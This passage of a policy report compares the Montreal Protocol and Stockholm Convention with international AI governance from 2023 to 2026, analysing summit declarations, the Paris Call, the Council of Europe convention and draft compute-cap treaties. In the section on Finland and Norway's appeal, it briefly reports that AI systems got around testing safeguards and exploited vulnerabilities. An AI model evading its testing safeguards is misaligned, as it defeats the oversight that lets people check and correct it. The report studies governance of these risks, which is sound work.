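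The PCB deadlines are a better test because they require something governments had not already done. The world had largely stopped making PCBs by 1993, but old transformers and capacitors still contain them. The convention requires parties to take such equipment out of use by 2025 and to make determined efforts to manage the waste safely by 2028. Melymuk, Blumenthal and colleagues estimated in *Persistent Problem* (2022) that more than 10 million tonnes of PCB-containing material remained, mostly in countries without the means to deal with it, and that at most 30 per cent of countries were on track for 2028. With stocks that large three years before the first deadline, many countries must have missed it.

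The same study contains a rare comparison between parties and a non-party. The Canadian province of Ontario and the Czech Republic had reduced their stocks of pure PCBs by 99 per cent in ten years. The United States, which never ratified the convention, had reduced its stock by about 3 per cent since 2006. The difference is weak evidence that the treaty had an effect, because Ontario and the Czech Republic are among the best performers, most parties have done much worse, and European Union law also bound the Czechs.

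DDT use has declined slowly. *Global trends in the production and use of DDT for control of malaria and other vector-borne diseases* (van den Berg et al., 2017) reports that annual use fell by about 30 per cent between 2001 and 2014, to a little under 4,000 tonnes, most of it in India. The negotiators allowed this use, so it doesn't violate the treaty, but it does limit how much the treaty can be said to have achieved.

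Article 16 of the Stockholm Convention requires the parties to evaluate its effectiveness periodically. The first evaluation, which they considered in 2017, called the convention an effective and dynamic framework but named inadequate implementation as the key problem. These findings are consistent only if "effective" means that the framework would work if countries carried it out.

The Stockholm Convention's weaker record is partly due to the chemicals it covers. CFCs came from a small number of factories, and closing a factory stops its supply. Most of the original persistent pollutants were already in fields, landfills and electrical equipment when the convention began, and somebody has to find and destroy them. Governments can only estimate how much dioxin escapes from waste fires and incinerators. Soil and oceans also release old pollutants into the air for decades, which makes the effect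 of new controls harder to measure.

The Stockholm Convention's effect would also be hard to detect, even if it were large, because so much data is missing. Many developing countries had no measurements from before the convention, and many parties submit their national reports late or not at all.

### Would governments have acted anyway?

*Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) argues that states usually obey their treaties because they sign ones that require little more than they would have done anyway. The paper was a response to scholars who had concluded that enforcement matters little, since states usually obey even when nobody punishes violations.

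One way to judge a treaty is by its depth, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. The more a treaty demands, the more a state gains by cheating while the others comply, so a deeper treaty needs a stronger threat of punishment to keep states complying. On this view, high compliance with a shallow treaty is no evidence that states would comply with a deep one.

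The 1985 Helsinki Protocol, a treaty on air pollution, provides good evidence of this pattern. The European governments that joined promised to cut sulphur emissions by 30 per cent. Several countries, including Britain and Poland, stayed out, so researchers could compare members with non-members. *Assessing the Effectiveness of International Environmental Agreements* (Ringquist and Kostadinova, 2005) found that members cut their emissions substantially, but that the protocol had no discernible effect once the analysis accounted for which kinds of country chose to join.

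Members of the Montreal Protocol can't be compared with non-members today, because every country has joined. In *The voluntary provision of a pure public good* (1997), the economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler instead examined how much 61 countries reduced their CFC emissions between 1986 and 1989. Many made large cuts even though the protocol required almost nothing in that period, since its freeze on CFCs began only in mid-1989. Richer countries tended to cut more, as one would expect if each country was simply protecting itself as far as it could afford. Murdoch and Sandler suggested that the protocol was more a symbol than a case of real cooperation.

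Some of the reductions that Murdoch and Sandler count as voluntary were probably early compliance, which weakens their argument. Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, and the industry had expected it for months. A manufacturer buying equipment in 1988 knew that CFC supplies were about to shrink and had good reason to plan for it. The first cuts were also the easiest, because replacing CFCs in spray cans cost little. The study can't show whether governments would have cut the more expensive uses, such as refrigeration, without the treaty.

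At Montreal, the European Community moved from supporting little more than a freeze on CFCs to accepting a 50 per cent cut, which is some evidence that negotiation changed policy. But in March 1989, after scientists had tied the Antarctic ozone hole to chlorine, its ministers decided to give up CFCs entirely by the end of the century. Governments that changed their minds so quickly might have done so without a treaty.

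The usual reply to the sceptics is that the parties later tightened the treaty. Under the 1987 limits alone, chlorine in the stratosphere would have kept rising, but the parties replaced the 50 per cent cut with a full phase-out, which rich countries completed for most uses of CFCs in 1996. The treaty therefore became much deeper than the one Murdoch and Sandler studied, and compliance stayed high. This reply is good but incomplete, because substitutes were getting cheaper and the scientific findings more alarming. A sceptic can say that the parties kept raising the legal requirement to match what they had become willing to do, so the tightened treaty may have been less deep than it looks.

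The cuts in developing countries are much harder for the sceptics to explain. Most of these countries had no domestic controls on CFCs in 1987, and their consumption was growing as more people bought refrigerators. The protocol required nothing of them until a freeze in 1999, followed by cuts of 50 per cent in 2005 and 85 per cent in 2007 and a full phase-out in 2010. Their consumption rose until the limits began to apply, then fell. Most were poorer than the countries whose voluntary cuts Murdoch and Sandler described, and other governments paid much of the cost of their phase-out.

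A rough calculation shows how much the participation of developing countries mattered. They consumed about 0.2 million of the 1.1 million tonnes of CFCs used in 1986. If rich countries had stopped using CFCs and consumption in developing countries had grown by an assumed 5 per cent a year, it would have reached the rich countries' 1986 level of 0.9 million tonnes by about 2017. Action by rich countries alone would have delayed the danger to the ozone layer by about three decades.

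### What each treaty is a precedent for

The Montreal Protocol's clearest achievement is the phase-out in developing countries. Its effect on the first cuts in rich countries is much less certain, since the United States had wanted deep cuts before the conference and Europe came to support them soon afterwards. The treaty very likely made the rich countries' phase-out faster and more complete, because each government could go further knowing that its competitors had to follow, but nobody has measured by how much.

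Levels of DDT and PCBs in people have fallen mostly because of national bans that predate the Stockholm Convention. The convention deserves more credit for the work to find and destroy old stocks in countries that had no programme of their own, and for restrictions on chemicals that the parties added later, before most countries had acted on them. The work on old stocks is well behind schedule, and the monitoring records for many of the added chemicals are still short.

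An AI treaty would have to restrain the leading AI producers, the United States and China. The Montreal Protocol is strong evidence that once the leading producers accept limits, a treaty can extend those limits to nearly everyone else and keep production from moving abroad, but it is much weaker evidence that a treaty can make leading producers accept limits they don't already want.

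## What the AI summits have produced

No AI summit has opened treaty negotiations, which is how the Montreal Protocol and the Stockholm Convention began. Governments have held four AI summits since 2023, and leaders met several more times in the autumn of 2026. None of the texts they published is legally binding, but some have had much more effect than others.

### Bletchley and Seoul

Britain hosted the first summit at Bletchley Park on 1–2 November 2023. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States, China and India, signed the Bletchley Declaration. They acknowledged that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm and agreed to study the risks together and keep meeting, but they set no limits. The Logic, a Canadian news site, reported that nearly 30 governments also agreed to set up a scientific network to follow advances in the field. Michelle Donelan, then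 Britain's technology secretary, told delegates that there was no consensus on how, when or even whether the risks would materialise.

The most practical result came on the second day, when Britain met a smaller group of governments that did not include China. They and several leading developers agreed that governments should help test new models before and after release. Britain and the United States each set up an institute for this work, and in late 2024 the two institutes jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. The summit also commissioned the expert assessment that became the International AI Safety Report.

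South Korea and Britain hosted the second summit, in Seoul, in May 2024. Ten countries and the European Union signed the leaders' declaration, and 27 countries and the Union signed a longer statement by ministers. China attended but signed neither. The declaration led to an international network of safety institutes, which first met that November. It still exists, but its new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, omits the word "safety". The ministers also said that by the next summit they would work out shared thresholds at which a model's risks become severe. They missed that deadline, and the next summit's declaration contained no thresholds.

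At Seoul, sixteen companies, one of them Chinese, made a separate set of promises called the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit and define the risks it considered intolerable. If a company could not keep a model's risks below its own thresholds, it would not develop or release the model. These are the most specific promises from any of the four summits. They had a deadline, and anyone could check whether a company had published a framework. By spring 2025 about a dozen companies had done so, including most of the leading American developers, although some were late. But each company chose its own thresholds and could change them later.

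### Paris and New Delhi

France renamed the series from "AI Safety Summit" to "AI Action Summit" when it hosted the third meeting in February 2025. Europe 1's *Sommet de Paris* reports that 61 countries, among them China, France and India, signed a declaration in favour of "open", "inclusive" and "ethical" AI. The signatories called for a global dialogue on governance and warned against concentration in the AI market. The summit also launched an observatory, led by the International Energy Agency, to track AI's energy use.

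The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris summit's declaration, for nearly opposite reasons. Vice-President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. A British government spokesperson complained that the declaration lacked "practical clarity on global governance". The columnist Parmy Olson, in *Paris AI summit's pinky promises aren't enough to keep us safe*, found almost nothing about safety in the declaration's 799 words. She thought the summit should have set a deadline for creating binding international law. Vance's objection is hard to explain by the requirements of such a weak text, so the US refusal probably reflected the new administration's dislike of the whole exercise.

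India hosted the fourth summit, the "AI Impact Summit", in New Delhi in February 2026. Eighty-six countries and two international organisations signed its declaration, and this time the United States, China and Britain were all among them. The text consists mostly of general principles and voluntary projects to spread AI's benefits. Several leading developers separately promised to share aggregated data on how people use their systems and to improve testing in more languages. Switzerland is to host the fifth summit in Geneva in 2027.

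Only two of the four summit declarations, those of Bletchley and New Delhi, bear the signatures of both the United States and China. Bletchley's signatories agreed that there was a problem. The New Delhi declaration has three times as many signatories, but it says less about the dangers of frontier AI and contains little that could constrain a developer. That fits the argument that more governments will join when a text requires less of them.

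In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejects all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. He repeated in New Delhi that it rejects global governance of AI. Read narrowly, the first statement leaves room for a treaty like the Montreal Protocol, under which each party controls its own factories through its own laws rather than through an international body. The second is broad enough to exclude nearly any multilateral treaty, though neither statement rules out a deal with China alone.

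### The Call for Control and the Security Council

Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a joint appeal on 21 September 2026, just before world leaders gathered at the United Nations. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) refers to recent cases in which AI systems got around testing safeguards and exploited vulnerabilities. According to the Finnish announcement, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), 22 leaders from 20 countries had joined by the launch. They included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya and Singapore, and the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen. The United States, China, India, Britain and France had not joined.

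The appeal asks companies for independent evaluation and mandatory testing before release, and asks governments to coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents. Its boldest request is that UN member states "explore creating an international institution", as quoted in Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026). The institution would set standards, enable verification, and bring states together when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds. Støre compared it to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). That agency sends inspectors into nuclear plants under legally binding agreements, so the comparison suggests a treaty even though the appeal doesn't mention one.

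Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the appeal neither creates an agency nor specifies the thresholds, so governments would have to negotiate both. Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a civil rights group in Berlin, objects to a world agreement because it would take years to negotiate while the companies carried on. He told cash.ch, in *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, that he would rather see the European Union and the United States enforce their existing laws, with prison sentences for executives and fines in the billions. The chemical treaties support him on timing, since the Montreal Protocol's binding controls came more than seven years after the first mandate. But governments can enforce existing laws while they negotiate a treaty, and one country's laws can't stop a developer from working in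 another.

The Security Council discussed AI on 23 September, with briefings from Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, but the meeting created no legal duties. The council can impose such duties on every UN member without ratification. In 2004 it used this power to require all states to pass laws to keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists and other non-state groups. It could in principle regulate frontier AI much faster than a treaty conference could. But the United States and China can each veto its resolutions, so this route needs the consent of both countries, as a useful treaty does.

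### The United States and China

President Trump and President Xi Jinping met in September. On 25 September the United States announced that the two countries would set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The Chinese government called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in a statement the next day. The governments planned another exchange by November.

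The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. In an interview quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he first said the agreement covered "any military decisions" by such systems, but later said it covered only a "major military operation". A drone that chose its own target in a minor skirmish would violate only the first version. He also didn't say what counts as involvement, which could mean approving each strike or only switching a system on. The two sides left other guardrails undefined.

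In November 2024 Xi and President Biden had agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The Shenzhen agreement covers more kinds of military action but is less precise. Both agreements concern how armed forces use AI, whereas a treaty on frontier AI would have to govern how companies build it. Bessent said the Shenzhen agreement would not affect the two countries' competition for AI supremacy. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips.

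The incident channel may prove more useful than the agreement on military decisions. A government that learns of a dangerous AI system in the other country can at least ask about it, and officials who talk regularly will find it easier to negotiate later. But neither side has promised to report anything in particular, and either can stop answering at any time.

### The Paris Call, clause by clause

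On 9 November, about 50 heads of government, company executives, researchers and officials met in person and by video at the invitation of President Emmanuel Macron. Their discussions began in June at the Group of Seven summit in Évian and resulted in the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which is separate from the 2025 Paris summit declaration.

The list of signatories grew quickly. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries, ten companies and four civil society organisations. A day later, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) also listed Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. By 23 November, Macron counted 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI signed. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that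 Google, Meta and China did not sign, and neither did the United States, although Bessent took part in the meeting.

The wording also varied between the published versions. The Canadian version describes agreement on the urgency of results in transparency, incident reporting and risk management. The Dutch version and the one on the French presidency's website, Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), add "verification". The word appears in the preamble and doesn't change anyone's commitments, but an adopted treaty would have a single wording.

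Most of the Paris Call is too vague for a signatory to violate. Governments "recognize the need" for laws that clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage. Developers "acknowledge" the risk that users will strip out a model's safeguards. The signatories see value in "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help" with incident reports. A government could do nothing about any of these and still comply. The promise to establish a common framework for evaluating models is a little stronger, but it has no deadline, so a signatory can always say that the work is continuing.

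A few clauses are firmer. Developers commit to implement ways of shutting down models within their control, including models in training or in use only inside the company. This is perhaps the easiest clause to test, because a developer either has such a mechanism or doesn't. However, the clause doesn't require developers to use the mechanism in any particular circumstances, and the words "within their control" exclude models that other people have downloaded and run themselves.

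Developers also commit to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. A company that discovered a serious danger and hid it would break this commitment, although outsiders might never find out. In the same sentence, developers commit to support independent evaluation, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company could probably claim to comply without changing how it works with outside evaluators.

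Governments commit to offer confidential channels through which whistleblowers can report systemic risks without retaliation. Anyone can check whether a country has such a channel. All signatories also agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository. A signatory that ran evaluations for years and published nothing would break this commitment, but each signatory decides what is sensitive, and no standard format has been agreed yet.

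The most strongly worded clause is a promise of "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards". The standards are those that national authorities have set or recognised, so the clause adds little where they are already law and nothing where there are none. A developer's duties under the clause therefore depend on the countries where it operates.

No clause of the Paris Call contains a date or a number, as the Montreal Protocol's limits did, or a procedure for deciding whether somebody has complied. The Seoul commitments of 2024 are more exact in one important respect, because they describe when a company must not build or release a model. The Paris Call lists those commitments as part of its groundwork but doesn't repeat that promise, even though many of its signatories were much more worried about AI by then.

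### Whether it matters that the Paris Call lacks teeth

CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the Paris Call lacks enforcement power, Stanciuc reports. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a technology law centre at the University of Ottawa, made the same complaint to Global News in *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?*. He does not object to the declaration's content, but he expects it to fail without regulators to follow up, because voluntary standards have failed before. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* questions how well the commitments can work without the two countries that lead in AI. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that the French presidency's announcement included no timetable or sanctions.

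ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) reports that the French presidency presents the Paris Call as the first declaration to bring together commitments from AI companies in support of a coordinated international response. That description is generous, since companies had already made commitments at Seoul. But the Paris Call does go further than Seoul by covering models that companies use only internally and by asking governments as well as companies to take specific steps. It also gives national regulators a list of measures that several leading developers have publicly accepted, which makes it harder for those developers to call the same measures unworkable when a legislature proposes them. In some countries, a company that breaks a public promise can also face action under consumer protection law.

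The Paris Call also has no review meetings like those that made the Helsinki Final Act effective without sanctions. This criticism is more useful than the one about sanctions, because review meetings would be easy to add. Macron could ask the signatories to report at the Geneva summit on their shutdown mechanisms, whistleblower channels and published evaluations. Governments might still disagree about how much to standardise. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed after the meeting that states could take different approaches to monitoring models.

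### Bridgetown and the G20

The UN and Barbados held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown on 23 November. At its close, Secretary-General António Guterres called on member states to begin discussing a "multilateral AI Risk Management Framework". It would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements and independent oversight of advanced models, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he wants governments to develop it within a year.

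His envoy for digital technologies, Amandeep Singh Gill, had already said the document would be a framework that countries could use to build their own safety institutions. "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation", he said in Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). The organisers planned no negotiated outcome and kept military uses off the agenda. The United States was to send a senior diplomat, and the organisers expected Chinese experts.

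The summit's published text, the Bridgetown Call to Action, mainly asks governments, companies and foundations to invest in AI capacity in poorer countries. Many governments there worry less about losing control of frontier AI than about being unable to access or test it. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, wanted both access and protection. She said that a government buying an AI system should be able, as a condition of the sale, to cut it off in an emergency.

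The next large meeting is the Group of Twenty (G20) summit, which the United States is due to host in Miami on 14–15 December. As of early December it had produced nothing on AI. Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027, and its prime minister, Andy Burnham, has said he will put AI at the top of the agenda. El Balad's *كارني يرحب بمبادرة رئيس الوزراء البريطاني لتعزيز التعاون الدولي بشأن الذكاء الاصطناعي* reported on 1 December that he wants clear controls on how companies develop the technology, and that he has asked Britain's AI Security Institute to work with industry on new international standards. The G20 includes the United States, China, India and the European Union, so it is better placed than the Paris Call to reach the governments that matter most. But it works by consensus and has no permanent staff, so another body would have to draft any treaty.

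### The record from 2023 to 2026

| Date | Text or result | Signatories | Legal status | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU, including the US, China and India | Declaration | Safety institutes, tests before release, expert report |
| May 2024 | Seoul Declaration and ministers' statement | 10 countries and the EU; 27 countries and the EU | Declarations | Network of institutes; no shared thresholds by the deadline |
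| May 2024 | Frontier AI Safety Commitments | 16 companies at first | Company pledges | About a dozen published frameworks by spring 2025 |
| February 2025 | Paris summit declaration | 61 countries, including China and India; not the US or UK | Declaration | Energy observatory |
| February 2026 | New Delhi declaration | 86 countries and two organisations, including the US and China | Declaration | Voluntary projects; next summit in Geneva in 2027 |
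| 21 September 2026 | Call for Control | Leaders of 20 countries and the European Commission at launch; 32 countries by 20 November | Declaration | Guterres welcomed it; no UN negotiation |
| 23 September 2026 | Security Council meeting | None | Briefing | None binding |
| 25 September 2026 | Dialogue and incident channel | US and China | Political arrangement | Further exchange planned by November |
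| 9 November 2026 | Paris Call | 18 leaders and 11 companies by 23 November; not the US or China | Declaration with company pledges | Open to new signatories; no review date |
| 19 November 2026 | Human involvement in military decisions | US and China | Political understanding | Guardrails undefined |
| 23 November 2026 | Bridgetown Call to Action; Guterres's request | No negotiated text | Appeal | Framework requested within a year |
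| 14–15 December 2026 | G20 summit in Miami | – | – | Not yet held; British presidency in 2027 |

### Which of these resembles a negotiating mandate

The 1985 mandate on ozone and the 1997 mandate on persistent pollutants each named a subject and an organiser and called for a legally binding text. None of the AI summit texts does all three.

Guterres's request comes closest to a treaty mandate in form. It has a subject and a deadline, and the UN could organise the talks. But member states have to make the decision, and Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to persuade them. The request also lacks the main part of a treaty mandate, a call for a binding agreement. The UN's own envoy says the framework is not a treaty. Even if governments met the deadline, they would have another non-binding document. It could still help later negotiators by settling technical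 questions first, as UNEP's 1986 workshops did.

The Call for Control has the more ambitious subject, since an institution that verifies what states and companies do would almost certainly need a treaty. But its supporters ask UN members only to "explore" the idea, and they name no organiser or date. The Call resembles the 1980 meeting in Norway that preceded the first ozone mandate, with the large difference that the United States attended that meeting. The 32 countries behind the Call could now take a proposal to the UN General Assembly, which can vote to open treaty negotiations.

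In December 2016 the UN General Assembly voted to negotiate a ban on nuclear weapons. The nuclear-armed states stayed away from the talks, and the other governments finished the text in seven months. The treaty entered into force in 2021, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it. Supporters of an AI treaty could probably get a similar mandate sooner than one that the United States and China accept, but the countries that matter most would probably not join the resulting treaty.

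The US–China dialogue includes both of the governments that a binding AI treaty would need, but they have not said they are working towards any text. If they decided to draft even a narrow agreement, such as a duty to report serious AI incidents to each other, that would be closer to a negotiating mandate than anything the summits have produced.

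## AI treaties negotiated or drafted outside the summits

Governments have adopted one binding treaty on AI, which the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries separate from the European Union, produced in 2024. It has not entered into force. In July 2026 China and 28 other countries signed an agreement to set up an AI organisation in Shanghai, and the UN has held talks on autonomous weapons since 2014. None of these efforts has limited how companies develop frontier AI, and the texts that would do so are drafts by researchers and campaigners.

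### The Council of Europe convention

The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law requires its parties to ensure that AI use respects the values in its title. For example, they must keep AI systems from undermining democratic institutions, according to TRT World's *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence*.

The work took about two years. All 46 member states took part, along with the European Union and 11 other states. Data Phoenix's *The Council of Europe opened a first ever international legally binding AI* lists the 11 states as the United States, Canada, Japan, Mexico, the Holy See, Australia, Argentina, Costa Rica, Israel, Peru and Uruguay. China and India were not among them. The Council's foreign ministers adopted the text on 17 May 2024.

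Negotiators disagreed about whether the convention had to cover private companies. The European Union's AI Act covers companies as well as public bodies, and governments cannot opt out. According to Javadi, in *What the Council of Europe's new treaty tells us*, the United States and its non-European allies wanted an opt-out in the convention, and the Europeans agreed to one because the Americans might otherwise have left the talks. The convention applies to public authorities and to companies that use AI on their behalf, as the Ukrainian legal news site Sud.ua explains. For all other companies, a government can either apply the convention's provisions directly or pursue the same aims by other measures. Negotiators also exempted AI systems used for national security and, at the United States' request, kept non-governmental organisations out of the drafting group.

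Javadi traces the American position to President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which he describes as covering only federal agencies. But the order also required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, *International Agreements on AI Safety*, 2025). The administration was therefore willing to impose some duties on AI companies at home, but less willing to do so by treaty.

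The Council of Europe says the convention covers the entire lifecycle of AI systems, but Villalobos and Maas write in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* that it exempts national defence and activities before deployment. The exemption for activities before deployment may be the largest gap for frontier AI, because a dangerous model could cause harm during training or testing, when only its developer has access to it. Villalobos and Maas also find that most of the convention's duties repeat international rules that already bind states.

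The United States, Britain and the European Union were among the ten that signed the Council of Europe's AI convention on the day it opened for signature, 5 September 2024. Canada and Japan signed during the Paris AI summit, on 11 February 2025 according to Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. Albania became the twenty-first signatory in June 2026, by the Council of Europe's count.

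Ratification has gone much more slowly. The convention needs only five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe members (Wahl, *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*). The European Union ratified on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026), but it isn't a member of the Council, so its ratification doesn't count toward those three. *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (Portfolio, 2026) reports that in September the Union was still the only one to have ratified. About 30 months have passed since ministers adopted the text, whereas the Montreal Protocol entered into force 16 months after its adoption, even though it had a stricter condition to meet.

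Portfolio reports an explanation by the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh, who calls the convention "expressive hard law". It has the form of a treaty, but for now it works mainly as a signal. The text is loose enough that a government can sign to show support for the world's first binding AI treaty without having to change much at home. Ratifying takes more domestic work, and it would bring closer the start of oversight by a Conference of the Parties, which would interpret the convention and monitor how governments carry it out. Some governments may prefer to delay that oversight.

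The European Union's ratification fits the argument that states mostly join treaties that require little more than they already do. The EU had passed the AI Act before ratifying, so the convention probably added little to its duties. The United States got the changes it wanted but has not ratified, which is the outcome that critics of consensus in the plastics talks warn about. The concession may still have been worth making if it also kept Japan and Canada involved, but neither has ratified.

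China is unlikely to join the convention. Once it is in force, a country outside the original group can join only if every party agrees. Villalobos and Maas recall that India has declined to sign the Council of Europe's 2001 treaty on cybercrime, partly because it had no role in writing it.

### The organisation in Shanghai

On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries met in Shanghai to sign an agreement establishing the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed for China, and UN Secretary-General Guterres attended, according to *Agreement on global AI organization signed* (2026) in the state-owned China Daily. The article doesn't name the other 28 countries.

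An agreement that creates an intergovernmental organisation is normally a treaty, and members usually owe the organisation at least money and cooperation. The provisions that China Daily describes concern the organisation itself, which is to be independent, follow the purposes of the UN Charter, have its headquarters in Shanghai, and promote the development of AI in a "beneficial, safe and equitable direction". The article mentions no requirement that members restrict what their developers build. China's foreign ministry has presented the project mainly as a way to spread the benefits of AI to poorer countries.

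Before the organisation existed, Villalobos and Maas had warned that AI governance could split in two. The United States and its allies might conclude a treaty on the safety of AI models, with duties loose enough to preserve their lead. China might then gather countries that felt excluded into a second treaty, with strong duties to share benefits and strict measures against risk. So far China has gathered a group of its own, but the rest of the prediction has not come true. The strict measures have not appeared, and America's allies have no treaty on model safety, since the Council of Europe convention is about human rights.

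The new organisation could eventually host treaty talks, as UNEP did for chemicals. But the United States rejects global governance of AI and would be especially reluctant to negotiate in a body that China founded and hosts.

### Autonomous weapons

The longest-running AI talks concern weapons that can select and attack targets without human control. Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation described the talks' origins to Goldberg, host of the podcast Global Dispatches. In 2013 a UN human rights investigator, Christof Heyns, warned that such weapons might target civilians in violation of the laws of war. Governments took up the subject in 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict particular weapons, such as incendiary devices and blinding lasers.

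The convention's parties met in Geneva in November 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed opening negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control. Guterres had set 2026 as the deadline for starting such negotiations. Most countries supported work on a new treaty, according to activists quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*. But the convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal.

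They agreed to "elaborate" on a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules. Advocacy groups blamed Russia above all for obstruction, but also the United States. Both countries want to develop such weapons freely. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a significant achievement, though she conceded that people could see it less favorably. Diplomats can keep working on a text, but after 13 years they still have no mandate to negotiate a treaty.

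Supporters of a ban could take the talks elsewhere. Governments did this for anti-personnel landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, concluding treaties outside the convention. Those treaties led many countries to give up the weapons, but the United States, Russia and China have joined neither. Javadi thinks a strong UN treaty on AI with few parties would be better than a weak one with many, because its members could work to persuade the rest. That makes sense for a treaty that helps people in the countries that join, such as one on human rights, but much less for limits on frontier AI.

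The European and Geneva talks suggest that supporters of a binding text have to narrow it or offer opponents something in return. Council of Europe negotiators got a binding text after they gave up uniform duties on companies and left out national security, defence and most of what happens before deployment. In Geneva, opponents of binding rules could block any text, and nobody offered them anything they wanted more than the weapons. None of the three forums set out to write limits on frontier AI, so these cases aren't evidence that governments have considered such limits and rejected them. The cases do show that the United States resists binding rules on its companies and on AI in its military, and a frontier AI treaty would need to cover both.

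### Drafts that would limit frontier AI

Most proposals for a frontier AI treaty start from a compute threshold. More capable models have tended to need more computation to train, and the large numbers of specialised chips this requires are easier to count than a model's abilities are to measure. Scholefield and colleagues reviewed proposals published since 2023 and found thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range. A fixed threshold becomes outdated as developers learn to train equally capable models with less computation.

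*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) is the simplest draft. Its parties would ban civilians and armed forces from developing, possessing or using any AI system above 10²⁴ FLOP. Developers of systems between 10²¹ and 10²⁴ FLOP would have to show that they had safeguards in place. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" above 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times Miotti's cap, and regulates such models without banning them. By most estimates, GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, was already above Miotti's cap. Governments would therefore have to withdraw products that many millions of people use, which is much more than the Montreal Protocol required of its parties in 1987.

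Miotti's draft leaves its main institution, an international agency to check compliance and adjust the thresholds, to later negotiations that the parties would promise to conduct in good faith. Until they agreed on one, they would meet at least once a year in Geneva and report suspected violations to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China each have a veto. The treaty would enter into force 60 days after the second ratification. Two countries without any large data centres could therefore bring it into force with no practical effect. The advantage of requiring only two ratifications is that the United States and China could start the treaty without waiting for anyone else.

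*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* is much more detailed. It is on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that AI far more capable than people would kill everyone if anyone built it with present methods. The draft comes with a warning that its writers are not policymakers or experts in international law. Its training limit is the same as Miotti's, 10²⁴ FLOP, with a lower limit of 10²³ FLOP for further training of existing models. The limit applies to new training, so people could in principle keep using the models they already have.

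In other respects the draft goes further than Miotti's. Parties would have to move any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, into facilities monitored by a new International Superintelligence Agency. They would also restrict research into better training methods and faster AI chips. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need the agency's approval. A council of 15 countries would oversee the agency and make most decisions by simple majority. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would have seats but no vetoes, so the United States or China could lose a vote on how much computation its own companies may use. Neither government seems likely to accept this unless it shares the writers' view of the danger.

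The draft also allows a party, as a last resort, to sabotage or bomb data centres in a country that is building superintelligence, whether or not that country has joined. It presents such attacks as self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that article covers responses to an armed attack, and training a model isn't obviously one. The parties could agree not to treat such strikes on each other as aggression, but they couldn't waive the rights of a country outside the treaty. The draft doesn't specify how many countries, or which ones, must ratify it before it takes effect.

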